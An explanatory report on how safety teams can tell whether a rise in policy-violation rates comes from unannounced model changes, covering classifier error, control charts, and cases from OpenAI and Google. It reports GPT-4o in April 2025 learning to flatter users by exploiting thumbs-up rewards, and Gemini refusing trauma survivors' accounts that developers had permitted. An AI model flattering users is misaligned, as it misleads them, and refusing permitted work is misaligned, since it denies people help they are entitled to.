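# Detecting unannounced model changes when policy violations suddenly rise

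## What a violation rate measures and what can make it rise

Companies that run AI chat products write a content policy, a list of what the product must not produce, such as explicit sexual content, help with violence, and harassment. The products run on large language models, programs that use billions of learned numbers, called weights, to generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A busy product has too many conversations for people to read them all, so a *classifier* marks each one as violating the policy or not. The classifier is a set of rules or a model, often a language model given a written description of the policy. The *violation rate* is the share of conversations the classifier flags, which safety teams track daily on a dashboard.

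Sometimes the violation rate jumps although nobody has announced a new model. An unannounced change to the model's weights is sometimes the cause, but a change in almost any other part of the system between a user's request and the reported rate can move the rate just as much.

In this report, an *operator* runs a product built on a model, and a *provider* hosts the model and answers requests through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. OpenAI is both the operator and the provider of ChatGPT. A small company that builds a story-writing app on OpenAI's API is an operator and a customer of OpenAI.

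### From a request to a point on the dashboard

A user of the story-writing app might ask for a love scene and then, in the next message, for a more explicit one than the policy allows. If more people ask for such scenes, the model will write more of them, and the violation rate can rise even though the model behaves exactly as it did last week.

The request carries the name of a model, and routing software decides which stored version answers. A *snapshot* is a version meant to stay fixed, usually named by a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a documentation page for developers, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its list of API changes, records updates to the alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. An app that requested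 chat-latest throughout that period changed models three times without an edit to its own code. Routing can also depend on what the user writes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company sends sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, so a fault in that routing would affect the conversations that a safety team worries about.

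The *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to act as a cheerful co-author and keep scenes suitable for teenagers. Software places it before the user's message, so editing one line can alter the answers in every conversation without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026 report such an edit, which gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality.

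The model then computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the model has only two words to choose from, and the unwanted one scores 7 lower than the other. The code picks the unwanted word about 9 times in 10,000 at *T* = 1, and about 29 times in 10,000 at *T* = 1.2. Changing a default in a settings file can therefore about triple the rate of a rare output without any change to the model's weights.

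Temperature is one setting in the *serving system*, which covers everything that turns weights into answers: routing, hardware, numerical precision, compilers and sampling code. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider may change its hardware or low-level arithmetic routines, or quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money. Even when nothing has changed, two identical requests can get slightly different probabilities, because other customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that an improved serving system ran GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the same weights. Nothing suggests that this affected safety. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and it advised customers who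 send images to rerun their evaluations.

An output filter may block the answer before the user sees it. If the filter breaks, users see text that it used to block. Finally, the classifier labels the conversation, and the dashboard shows flagged conversations divided by all conversations. This rate therefore describes the whole system. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that OpenAI's own failure rates do not isolate the model, because they were measured with all deployed safeguards in place.

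A lab that runs its own product can inspect nearly every stage, while an API customer sees only its own parts and has to infer the rest.

| Stage | What can change | What the lab can inspect | What an API customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Users, topics, languages | All traffic in the product | Its own users' traffic |
| Routing | Which snapshot answers | Routing logs | The model name and public changelogs |
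| System prompt | Wording | Every version | Its own text, but nothing the provider adds |
| Model | Weights | Deployment records | Nothing directly |
| Sampling and serving | Temperature, precision, hardware, code | Settings and code history | The settings it sends and, on some endpoints, log probabilities |
| Output filter | Rules, thresholds, faults | Filter logs | Blocked requests |
| Classifier | Version, threshold, instructions | Everything | Everything, if it runs its own |

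Log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to candidate tokens, and they are the closest an outsider gets to seeing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints (addresses that answer API requests) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return them or accept a custom temperature. An independent researcher is in a worse position than a customer, since labs can sample their users' conversations and, as Sheahan and Carroll note, outside evaluators generally cannot.

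### The observed rate and the true rate

The dashboard shows what the classifier flags. The *true violation rate*, the share of conversations that really break the policy, is something a team can only estimate. Two properties of the classifier connect them. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged. Then:

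observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts real violations that the classifier catches, and the second counts false alarms. Suppose the story-writing app handles 200,000 conversations a day with a true violation rate of 0.10%, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The classifier flags 180 of the 200 conversations that break the policy. It also flags one in a thousand of the 199,800 acceptable ones, or about 200. That makes 380 flags in total, so the dashboard shows a rate of 0.19%.

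Slightly more than half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the classifier sounds excellent. This is common when the event being measured is rare. In a footnote on its mental-health figures, OpenAI gives the example of screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at the image-sharing company Pinterest for over a year. It gives nearly the same example, in which a true violation rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% make about half of all measured violations false.

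The example is of a realistic size. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published rates from ChatGPT traffic, and disallowed sexual content came to 88.7 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 and 110.2 with GPT-5.4, or roughly 0.1%. (Those are graders' outputs, hence observed rates, and they count single answers where the example counts conversations.)

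Turning the formula around gives an estimate of the true rate, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after its 1978 authors:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction works well when violations are common and badly when they are rare. With a measured flag rate of 0.19%, lowering the assumed specificity from 99.9% to 99.85% reduces the estimated true rate from 0.10% to about 0.04%, and lowering it to 99.8% makes the estimate negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced this problem when it used a classifier to find cases of pregnancy in police crash reports, where about one report in a thousand was a real case. It therefore applied the correction only inside a preselected group where some 78% of the reports were real cases. Low sensitivity causes a different error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model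 judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns in a company's transaction agents, and concluded that a flag rate near zero from such a judge is no evidence that the true rate is low.

In the story-writing app, a team can count the false alarms by reading the day's 380 flagged conversations. The 20 violations the classifier missed are much harder to find because they are among 199,620 unflagged conversations.

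### Whether the jump is chance

One morning the dashboard reads 0.29%. That is 580 flagged conversations where the team expected 380.

If each conversation had the same independent chance of being flagged, the daily rate would have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the usual rate and *n* is the number of conversations per day. With *p* = 0.19% and *n* = 200,000, this is about 0.01 percentage points. The rise of 0.10 points is about ten standard deviations, which chance would essentially never produce.

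But conversations are not independent, because one person can have many. Suppose 280 of the usual 380 flags come from users with one flag each, and the other 100 come from five heavy users with 20 each. If such users come and go at random, the variance of the daily count is 280 × 1² + 5 × 20² = 2,280, which gives a standard deviation of 48 flags instead of 19. The jump is then about four standard deviations instead of ten, which is still hard to attribute to chance. Yet a single person who ran a script overnight and collected 200 flags would account for all of it, so it makes sense to count the distinct users behind the new flags early on. Dobi and colleagues see a related effect at Pinterest, where the rate is a share of views and a few heavily viewed items can dominate a day's estimate. Their daily figures are also correlated from one day to the next, which makes a weekly average noisier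 than a formula that treats days as independent would imply.

Violation rates vary for other reasons too. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the median variation during one model's lifetime was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the reverse was true for the categories that changed most. They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts during those periods. Some of the variation must also be sampling noise, because a category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 yields about ten cases in the 200,000 conversations they had for each of the older models. Still, a safety team that knows only the textbook standard deviation will greatly overestimate how unusual many ordinary weeks are. It can estimate the noise better from its own record of days with no known changes.

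Once the team has a realistic estimate of the standard deviation, it can automate the alarm. The usual tool for detecting sudden changes is the Shewhart control chart, which plots each day's reading against limits set three standard deviations above and below the baseline. With a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, the limits here are 0.16% and 0.22%. With the larger standard deviation for an app with heavy users, the upper limit is about 0.26%. A reading of 0.29% is above both upper limits.

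Slow changes get past this chart. Let the observed rate creep up to 0.20% and stay there, one standard deviation above the baseline (taking the smaller figure). Each day then has only a 2.3% chance of crossing 0.22%, and the average wait for an alarm is 44 days. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead of judging each day alone:

new sum = max(0, old sum + reading − baseline − *k*)

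The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold *h*. Common choices are half a standard deviation for *k* and five standard deviations for *h*, here 0.005 and 0.05 percentage points. On ordinary days, subtracting *k* pulls the sum back towards zero. At a steady 0.20%, the sum gains 0.005 points a day on average and reaches the threshold in about ten days. This agrees with a rule of thumb in SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a statistics software manual, that a CUSUM scheme designed for shifts of one standard deviation detects them about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart. Either method sounds the alarm on the first morning after the jump to 0.29%.

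The technique comes from factory quality control, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard, covers both measurements and yes-or-no data such as flags. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to deployed language models, to detect departures from the baseline quickly while keeping false alarms rare. It also warns that a departure may begin in the prompts, the model, the tools or the policy that governs refusals. An alarm from either chart shows when something changed, but not what changed.

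### What would produce 0.29%

If the classifier works as before, the reversed formula gives a true rate of (0.29% − 0.10%) ÷ 0.899, or about 0.21%. Conversations that break the policy would have risen from 200 a day to a little over 420.

New weights could raise the violation rate. Williams and colleagues report that the rate of hateful content in ChatGPT answers rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and that the rate of sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI had announced both releases, but an unannounced release could raise the rate in the same way.

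An edited system prompt, a higher temperature, a broken output filter or an influx of users who want explicit scenes could also double the true rate. The measured rate can also rise while the true rate stays the same. If the true rate stays at 0.10% but the classifier's specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the formula again gives 0.29%, because the classifier wrongly flags one more conversation per thousand acceptable ones. Rolling back the model would not fix a classifier that has started to flag kissing, for example. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues for distinguishing such causes because a wrong answer may come from a missing safeguard, an outdated document store or a provider's silent update, and each needs a different repair.

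The reading of 0.29% is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it reveals almost nothing about what. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, likewise treats detecting drift as separate from finding its cause or consequences. To find what changed, an investigator has to hold some stages fixed and vary others.

### Counts, rates and blocked messages

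Teams also get confused when they use the same name for different numbers. Suppose the app's traffic doubles to 400,000 conversations a day while the true violation rate falls to 0.08%. Conversations that break the policy rise from 200 to 320 a day and flags rise from 380 to nearly 690, so moderators have more work. But the flagged rate on the dashboard falls from 0.19% to 0.17%, because the average conversation is safer.

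A violation rate also depends on its denominator. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a few of those users started sending twice as many messages, the share of messages would rise even though the share of users stayed the same.

Counts of blocked messages are even more misleading, because the filter sits between the model and the user. If the classifier reads only what users receive, tightening the filter raises the number of blocks and lowers the violation rate, while a filter failure cuts blocks to zero and raises the violation rate. If the model itself starts to write more explicit scenes, both may rise. Retries also inflate the count, since one frustrated user who presses "try again" five times can add five blocks in a single conversation. Since June 2026, OpenAI has given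 API customers a safety dashboard of blocked requests, sorted by end user. It is useful for finding a user who is sending requests with a script, but a customer that treated it as a violation rate could mistake a broken filter for a drop in violations.

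## New weights without an announcement: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a version that flattered its users. It withdrew the new version within days and then published an unusually detailed account of how it had trained, tested and released the update. Few other cases show, from the developer's own account, how a public model's weights can change with so little notice.

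This fault is usually called *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April, and staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Users complained almost immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. For this New York Times investigation, they and colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

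By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update had failed. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which is much quicker than replacing a model, and on Monday the 28th it began rolling back to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) stresses that OpenAI had changed the weights as well as the prompt. He wished OpenAI had given the new version an official identifier, and had to make up a name for it himself. Users saw the name "GPT-4o" before, during and after the episode.

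The order of the repairs makes the evidence a little harder to interpret. If answers improved on Monday, the edited prompt and the return of the old weights could both have contributed. A rollback tests the weights more cleanly when nothing else changes at the same time.

The old version was a flawed baseline too. OpenAI internally called the April update HH and the late-March version it replaced GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the flattery on "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI still went back to GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An investigator who compared HH with GG would therefore have measured only the latest step of a change that had started earlier.

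### How a reward for thumbs-up could teach flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that score well on several reward signals more likely. These signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

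The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. With only two signals, the total would be:

total reward = *w* × primary signal + (1 − *w*) × thumbs signal

A modest change in the weights can reverse which answer the model learns to give. In an invented example, a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* = 0.6, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. With *w* = 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and training starts to favour flattery.

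OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory also made the flattery worse for some users, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

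Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. He notes that people press thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, but that it is less clear who presses thumbs-up and why.

The explanation is plausible, and the teams that examined HH afterwards reached much the same conclusion. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither of its accounts includes a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. The evidence that the new weights caused the flattery is much stronger than the evidence about which part of the training was responsible.

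### The checks that the update passed

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.

The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Flattering an ordinary user who wants reassurance about a bad decision generally fell outside both categories. OpenAI also tested for some other misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

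OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the candidate models to a small share of users and comparing those users' reactions with everyone else's. HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. This evidence was weaker than it seemed, because OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing.

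The only warning came from human testing. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch told OpenAI that this one "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the concerns were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

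Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, called this the biggest mistake. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that a lab checks hundreds of signals before a release, and it is hard to let a gut feeling overrule them. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy.

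### Why the violation rate could stay flat

The story-writing app described earlier has 200,000 conversations a day and 380 flags. If a new model started to praise terrible manuscripts, the number of conversations with dishonest praise might rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a day. The content policy covers explicit scenes, violence and harassment, so all 10,000 would count as acceptable. The classifier wrongly flags about one acceptable conversation in a thousand, whether or not it contains flattery, so the dashboard would still show about 380 flags and a rate of 0.19%.

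The policy the classifier applies does not mention sycophancy, so a better classifier would not help. The team would have to define sycophancy and measure it separately.

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If flattery had led to conversations that most people would call dangerous, those searches could have missed them. OpenAI's account gives no violation rate for that weekend. The rate may have changed a little, but user feedback made the problem obvious.

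Five weeks later, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, because "our automated monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags". It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The change had apparently affected safety as well, and this time the classifiers could detect the fault. OpenAI did not publish the size of the increase or say which categories rose.

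The o4-mini case is also the closest match to an unexplained jump in violations. OpenAI's model release notes record the withdrawal of that snapshot but not its deployment. Anyone outside the company who noticed more violations on 4 June and checked the notes would have found no new version of o4-mini listed.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI did mention the April update publicly. On the 25th, Altman posted that GPT-4o had improved in "intelligence and personality", and the release notes for that day mention better memory and problem-solving along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later admitted that it had said too little, and explained that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

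OpenAI promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to list their known limitations. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI's release notes have partially improved since then. They have disclosed some very small changes, such as an instruction in May 2025 that helped GPT-4o call its image tool, and an update in March 2026 that made GPT-5.3 Instant end fewer answers with teasers. But the o4-mini snapshot went out about a month after the promise. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI also reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on answers, and by mistake cut the "Extended" setting too. It disclosed this in an entry dated 4 February, when it restored the setting. The weights had not changed, but users who saw worse answers in January had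 no note to explain them.

Few entries list limitations, though the one for a June 2025 update to voice mode lists odd variations in pitch and rare sounds resembling advertisements. Most entries for text model updates describe what improved.

For larger releases, OpenAI gives more detail in system cards, its reports on safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for two models released on 6 August 2026, reports several regressions. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The tests are deliberately difficult, and the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI released the model because online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. This is a better reason than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the online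 experiments checked for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction.

The card has sections on disallowed content, emotional reliance, jailbreaks and hallucinations, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it without publishing the scores. An outsider cannot confirm from the card alone that OpenAI kept the promise.

### The swearing reports of August 2026

In August 2026 users noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear. One recipe included an expletive in the quantity of sliced green onions. An operator whose content policy bans profanity could see a change like this as a sudden rise in violations.

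This time OpenAI had announced new models. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 6 August, introduced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users. It promised more focused answers and fewer factual errors but did not mention swearing. Neither did the August, September or October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says the swearing began around the time free users moved to Luna. OpenAI declined to comment. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect the new weights, but the evidence consists of anecdotes and screenshots. Neither this article nor TechRadar's first-hand account identifies the model that wrote the examples, and nobody has published swearing rates from before and after 6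 August.

Many users thought that ChatGPT was copying their style. One woman joked that she had "broken" it with her profanity. But *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, an article by Вильтовский on the Russian site Lifehacker, quotes a Reddit user who rejected this explanation because he never swears. Copying alone also wouldn't explain why the swearing began in August. Unless users suddenly began to swear more that month, something must have made ChatGPT more likely to copy them.

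TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, published on 20 August, offers another theory. OpenAI had updated its Model Spec that week, and the document treats avoiding swearing as a default that context can override. The writer had said "God damn" in his chat before ChatGPT used a stronger word. He admits he does not know whether OpenAI intended the change. The theory also fits the dates poorly if the swearing began early in August, before that update. And publishing the document would not change the model unless OpenAI also trained or instructed it to follow the new version.

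Counting how often a behavior occurs would help a great deal in detecting changes that a release announcement leaves out. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that OpenAI found ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI checked because a safety researcher asked for the word to be included in a study of the chatbot's verbal habits. It had announced the model on time, but it could not have announced the habit then because it had not yet measured it. It published the finding months after the release.

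### How much a missing release note proves

The more often a provider promptly documents new weights, the more justified an investigator is in ruling them out when there is no release note.

Suppose the investigator thinks, before reading the notes, that there is a 30% chance the weights changed. If the provider promptly documents 90% of weight changes, finding no note lowers that chance to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If the provider documents only 20% of them, finding no note lowers it only to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%.

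For a major release, the higher figure is more realistic because companies want people to know about new products. For small updates, nobody outside the provider knows the figure, because the notes don't show how many changes it left out. The o4-mini snapshot appears in the notes only because it went wrong, and users might never have heard of it if the content flags had stayed level. A missing note is therefore weak evidence that no small update changed the weights.

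Release dates can also be misleading. In an A/B test, some users get the new weights before the official launch, and during a gradual rollout the overall violation rate combines the old model's rate with the new one's. If the old model's rate is 0.19% and the new one's is 0.29%, a dashboard will show 0.24% when half of the traffic has moved. An investigator inside the lab can use deployment records to calculate a separate rate for each version. Outsiders have to send the same prompts again and compare the answers, as researchers later did with GPT-5 through a single endpoint name.

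## A dated name that pointed to another model: Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025

An operator can try to avoid surprises like the GPT-4o update by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. This did not work for customers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. From 6 May, Google answered requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a name that contains the date 25 March, with a newer model, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. The customers' code had not changed, and their requests still succeeded.

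### What Google had announced

Google had released the March model under two names. The Gemini API release notes list a free experimental version, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, on 25 March, and a paid preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, on 4 April. The 6 May entry introduces the 05-06 model and adds that the paid March name "will automatically point to the new version". *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), Google's announcement of the new model, gave the same information near the end and said existing customers did not need to do anything.

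Google announced the redirect on the day it took effect, in places that a busy developer could easily miss, so the many developers who called it silent were only half right. Willison (2025), a co-creator of the Django web framework, rushed out software support for the new name before he reached the end of the announcement and learned that the old name now led to the same model. He objected that a name with a clear date in it should not suddenly mean a brand new model. People who used Gemini through Google's own app had less information because, as 9to5Google (2025) reported that week, the app did not indicate the change.

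On 26 June Google pointed the dated name at gemini-2.5-pro, the stable release, and in November it scheduled the name's shutdown for 2 December. On that timetable the name worked for 242 days, but the March model handled requests for only the first 32. An operator that logged only the name it requested would not have seen that three different models had handled requests under that name.

### How developers noticed

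Many developers first noticed the change when they got an error. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread that the user H_Express started on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Others found that answers stopped early, and suspected that the new model was writing more thinking tokens. These tokens are the intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer, and they count towards the output limit.

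One of them posted part of a response from an app that had requested the March model. The version field read "models/gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06", which showed that the May model had answered. The error occurred because the model had reached the default output limit of 8,192 tokens. The prompt had 8,920 tokens and the total was 17,112, a difference of exactly 8,192. Another developer in the thread got a broken application working again by raising the limit to 32,000.

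The version field helps only developers who check it. One developer posted later in the thread that they had received truncated answers for a week and spent hours looking for the fault in their own code. They had assumed that a name Google no longer served would produce a bad response. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a customer who had received an email about the end of the 05-06 model asked what would happen to 03-25, which their company was still using. Another user replied that 03-25 had gone weeks earlier.

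The redirect did not affect every route to the March model. On 7 May a user reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the free experimental name still returned its own version, but Google later paused free access. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describes a developer's later test on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. The developer fixed the random seed, set the temperature to zero and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts from different model names. The paid March name gave the same outputs as the experimental March name and completely different outputs from the May name. The paid March name therefore led to the March model on Vertex AI, although it led to the May model on the Gemini API.

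That post gives neither the prompts nor the number of runs, so it is hard to say how strong the test was. But the developer had good reason to run it. Vertex AI also returned a version name that showed no redirect, and the developer did not want to rely on that name when the dispute was about whether such names were accurate.

The redirect also made an old error harder to correct. Aider is a coding tool with a public leaderboard, and its developers had reported that the March model completed their benchmark for $6.32. Aider's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost* (2025) explains that the true cost was higher because a software library had left reasoning tokens out of its count. The developers could not measure the cost again because the March version was no longer available. The May version cost about $37, but nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the new model rather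 than the faulty count.

### Whether a date is a promise

H_Express accepted that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change, but objected because this model's name included a date. H_Express argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had taught developers that a dated name means a fixed snapshot, and that researchers who publish benchmark results depend on this convention. In the thread, H_Express asked Google to restore the March model, or at least to promise that only names containing "latest" would ever be redirected to a different model.

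Other developers had little sympathy. One asked what people thought "not for production" meant, and another argued that preview models customarily move to newer versions without notice. H_Express answered that Google had done this only with undated names. Google's release notes offer some support for this, since the earlier redirects they explicitly describe involve undated names such as gemini-1.5-flash, which Google moved to a new version in November 2024.

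Google probably broke no promise by pointing the dated name to another model. Its documentation from March 2025 warned that an experimental model "can be swapped for another without prior notice" and described these models as available in preview and not for production use. However, Google wrote that documentation before it began to charge for the March model under a separate preview name, and most customers would read a dated name as a promise that the model would not change.

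For anyone diagnosing a fault, a more important objection came from a developer in the thread who would have preferred the endpoint to go offline, because they would have known at once that the app was down. The redirect kept the app running but changed its behavior. Google Cloud's documentation now describes a stricter approach for Vertex AI, where a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

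Google replied formally after eight days, according to the thread's updated title. It promised to take developers' feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" into account, but did not restore the March model or promise to keep dated names fixed.

### What providers promise in late 2026

Google has since made its policy clearer. As of July 2026, its model page promises at least two weeks' notice before Google deprecates a preview model, and two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias. Google makes no such promise for experimental models. It says only that stable models "usually don't change", and recommends them for most production apps.

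Google now redirects stable names too. On 8 October 2026 it announced in its release notes that requests for gemini-3.7-flash were going to gemini-3.8-flash. The older model had been generally available for only eight weeks, and the notes contain no earlier warning. On 18 September Google had written that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. It gave that notice on 2 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's entries, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December. This moved customers from Google's larger Pro line to its cheaper Flash line, and the new model does not accept the old sampling settings.

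An operator whose violation rate jumped on 1 December 2026 might therefore see that its code still requests gemini-2.5-pro and wrongly conclude that the model is the same. Checking the returned version should reveal the change.

OpenAI separates dated snapshots from aliases such as chat-latest more sharply than Google does. In November 2023 it introduced a response field called system_fingerprint, which identifies the backend configuration that produced an answer. A change in this field could alert a customer to a change in the serving system even when the model name stayed the same. Customers can check whether their endpoint returns it. Anthropic told customers in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and did not change.

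These promises cover models and not the rest of the serving system, and customers cannot check them directly.

### The app for trauma survivors

The best-known complaint about the May update came from Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane whose platform turned survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. Gemini's safety-filter settings let developers allow content that Google would otherwise block. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, which relays reporting by The Register, says the update appeared to have made these settings unusable. Darcy said Gemini now refused survivors' accounts even though he had set the filters to allow them.

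*You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a first-hand forum post about what appears to be the same app, reports that even with every filter disabled, the new model shut the conversation down, produced empty boilerplate or replied that it could not help. According to the post, the app had worked before, and therapists had started to use it.

The refusals are credible, but their cause is uncertain. Google's filters may have ignored the settings, or the new weights may have made the model itself more likely to refuse. A written reply such as "I can't help with that" fits the second explanation better, since a filter normally withholds an answer instead of writing one. But a user of Google's AI Studio, who preferred the new model's writing to the old one's, reported that the filter for sexual content had definitely changed. The Gemini API reports why each answer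 ended, with a separate value for answers that a safety filter stopped, so a few logged responses could have shown whether a filter was responsible. Google confirmed that it knew about the report but gave no cause.

The connection with the redirect is weaker still. The post attributes the problem to the 05-06 model but doesn't name the model the app requested, and another forum user brought up the redirect. If the developer had requested the new name, the redirect played no part. More refusals would also tend to lower a violation rate, so a dashboard could have shown an improvement on the day the app stopped working for its users.

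### A record for every request

The surest way to find out which model version answered a past request is to have recorded the version at the time. An operator can store a few short fields with each request, and a lab can store more.

| Field | What it identifies | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requested name | The model that the operator's code asked for | The provider can point the name at another model |
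| Returned version | The provider's label for the model that answered | The same label can cover different serving systems |
| Fingerprint | The provider's label for a backend configuration | The provider decides which changes alter it |
| Weight hash | The exact file of weights | Only someone who holds the file can compute it |
| Signature on the model file | The organisation that issued the file | It does not prove that a server loaded the file |
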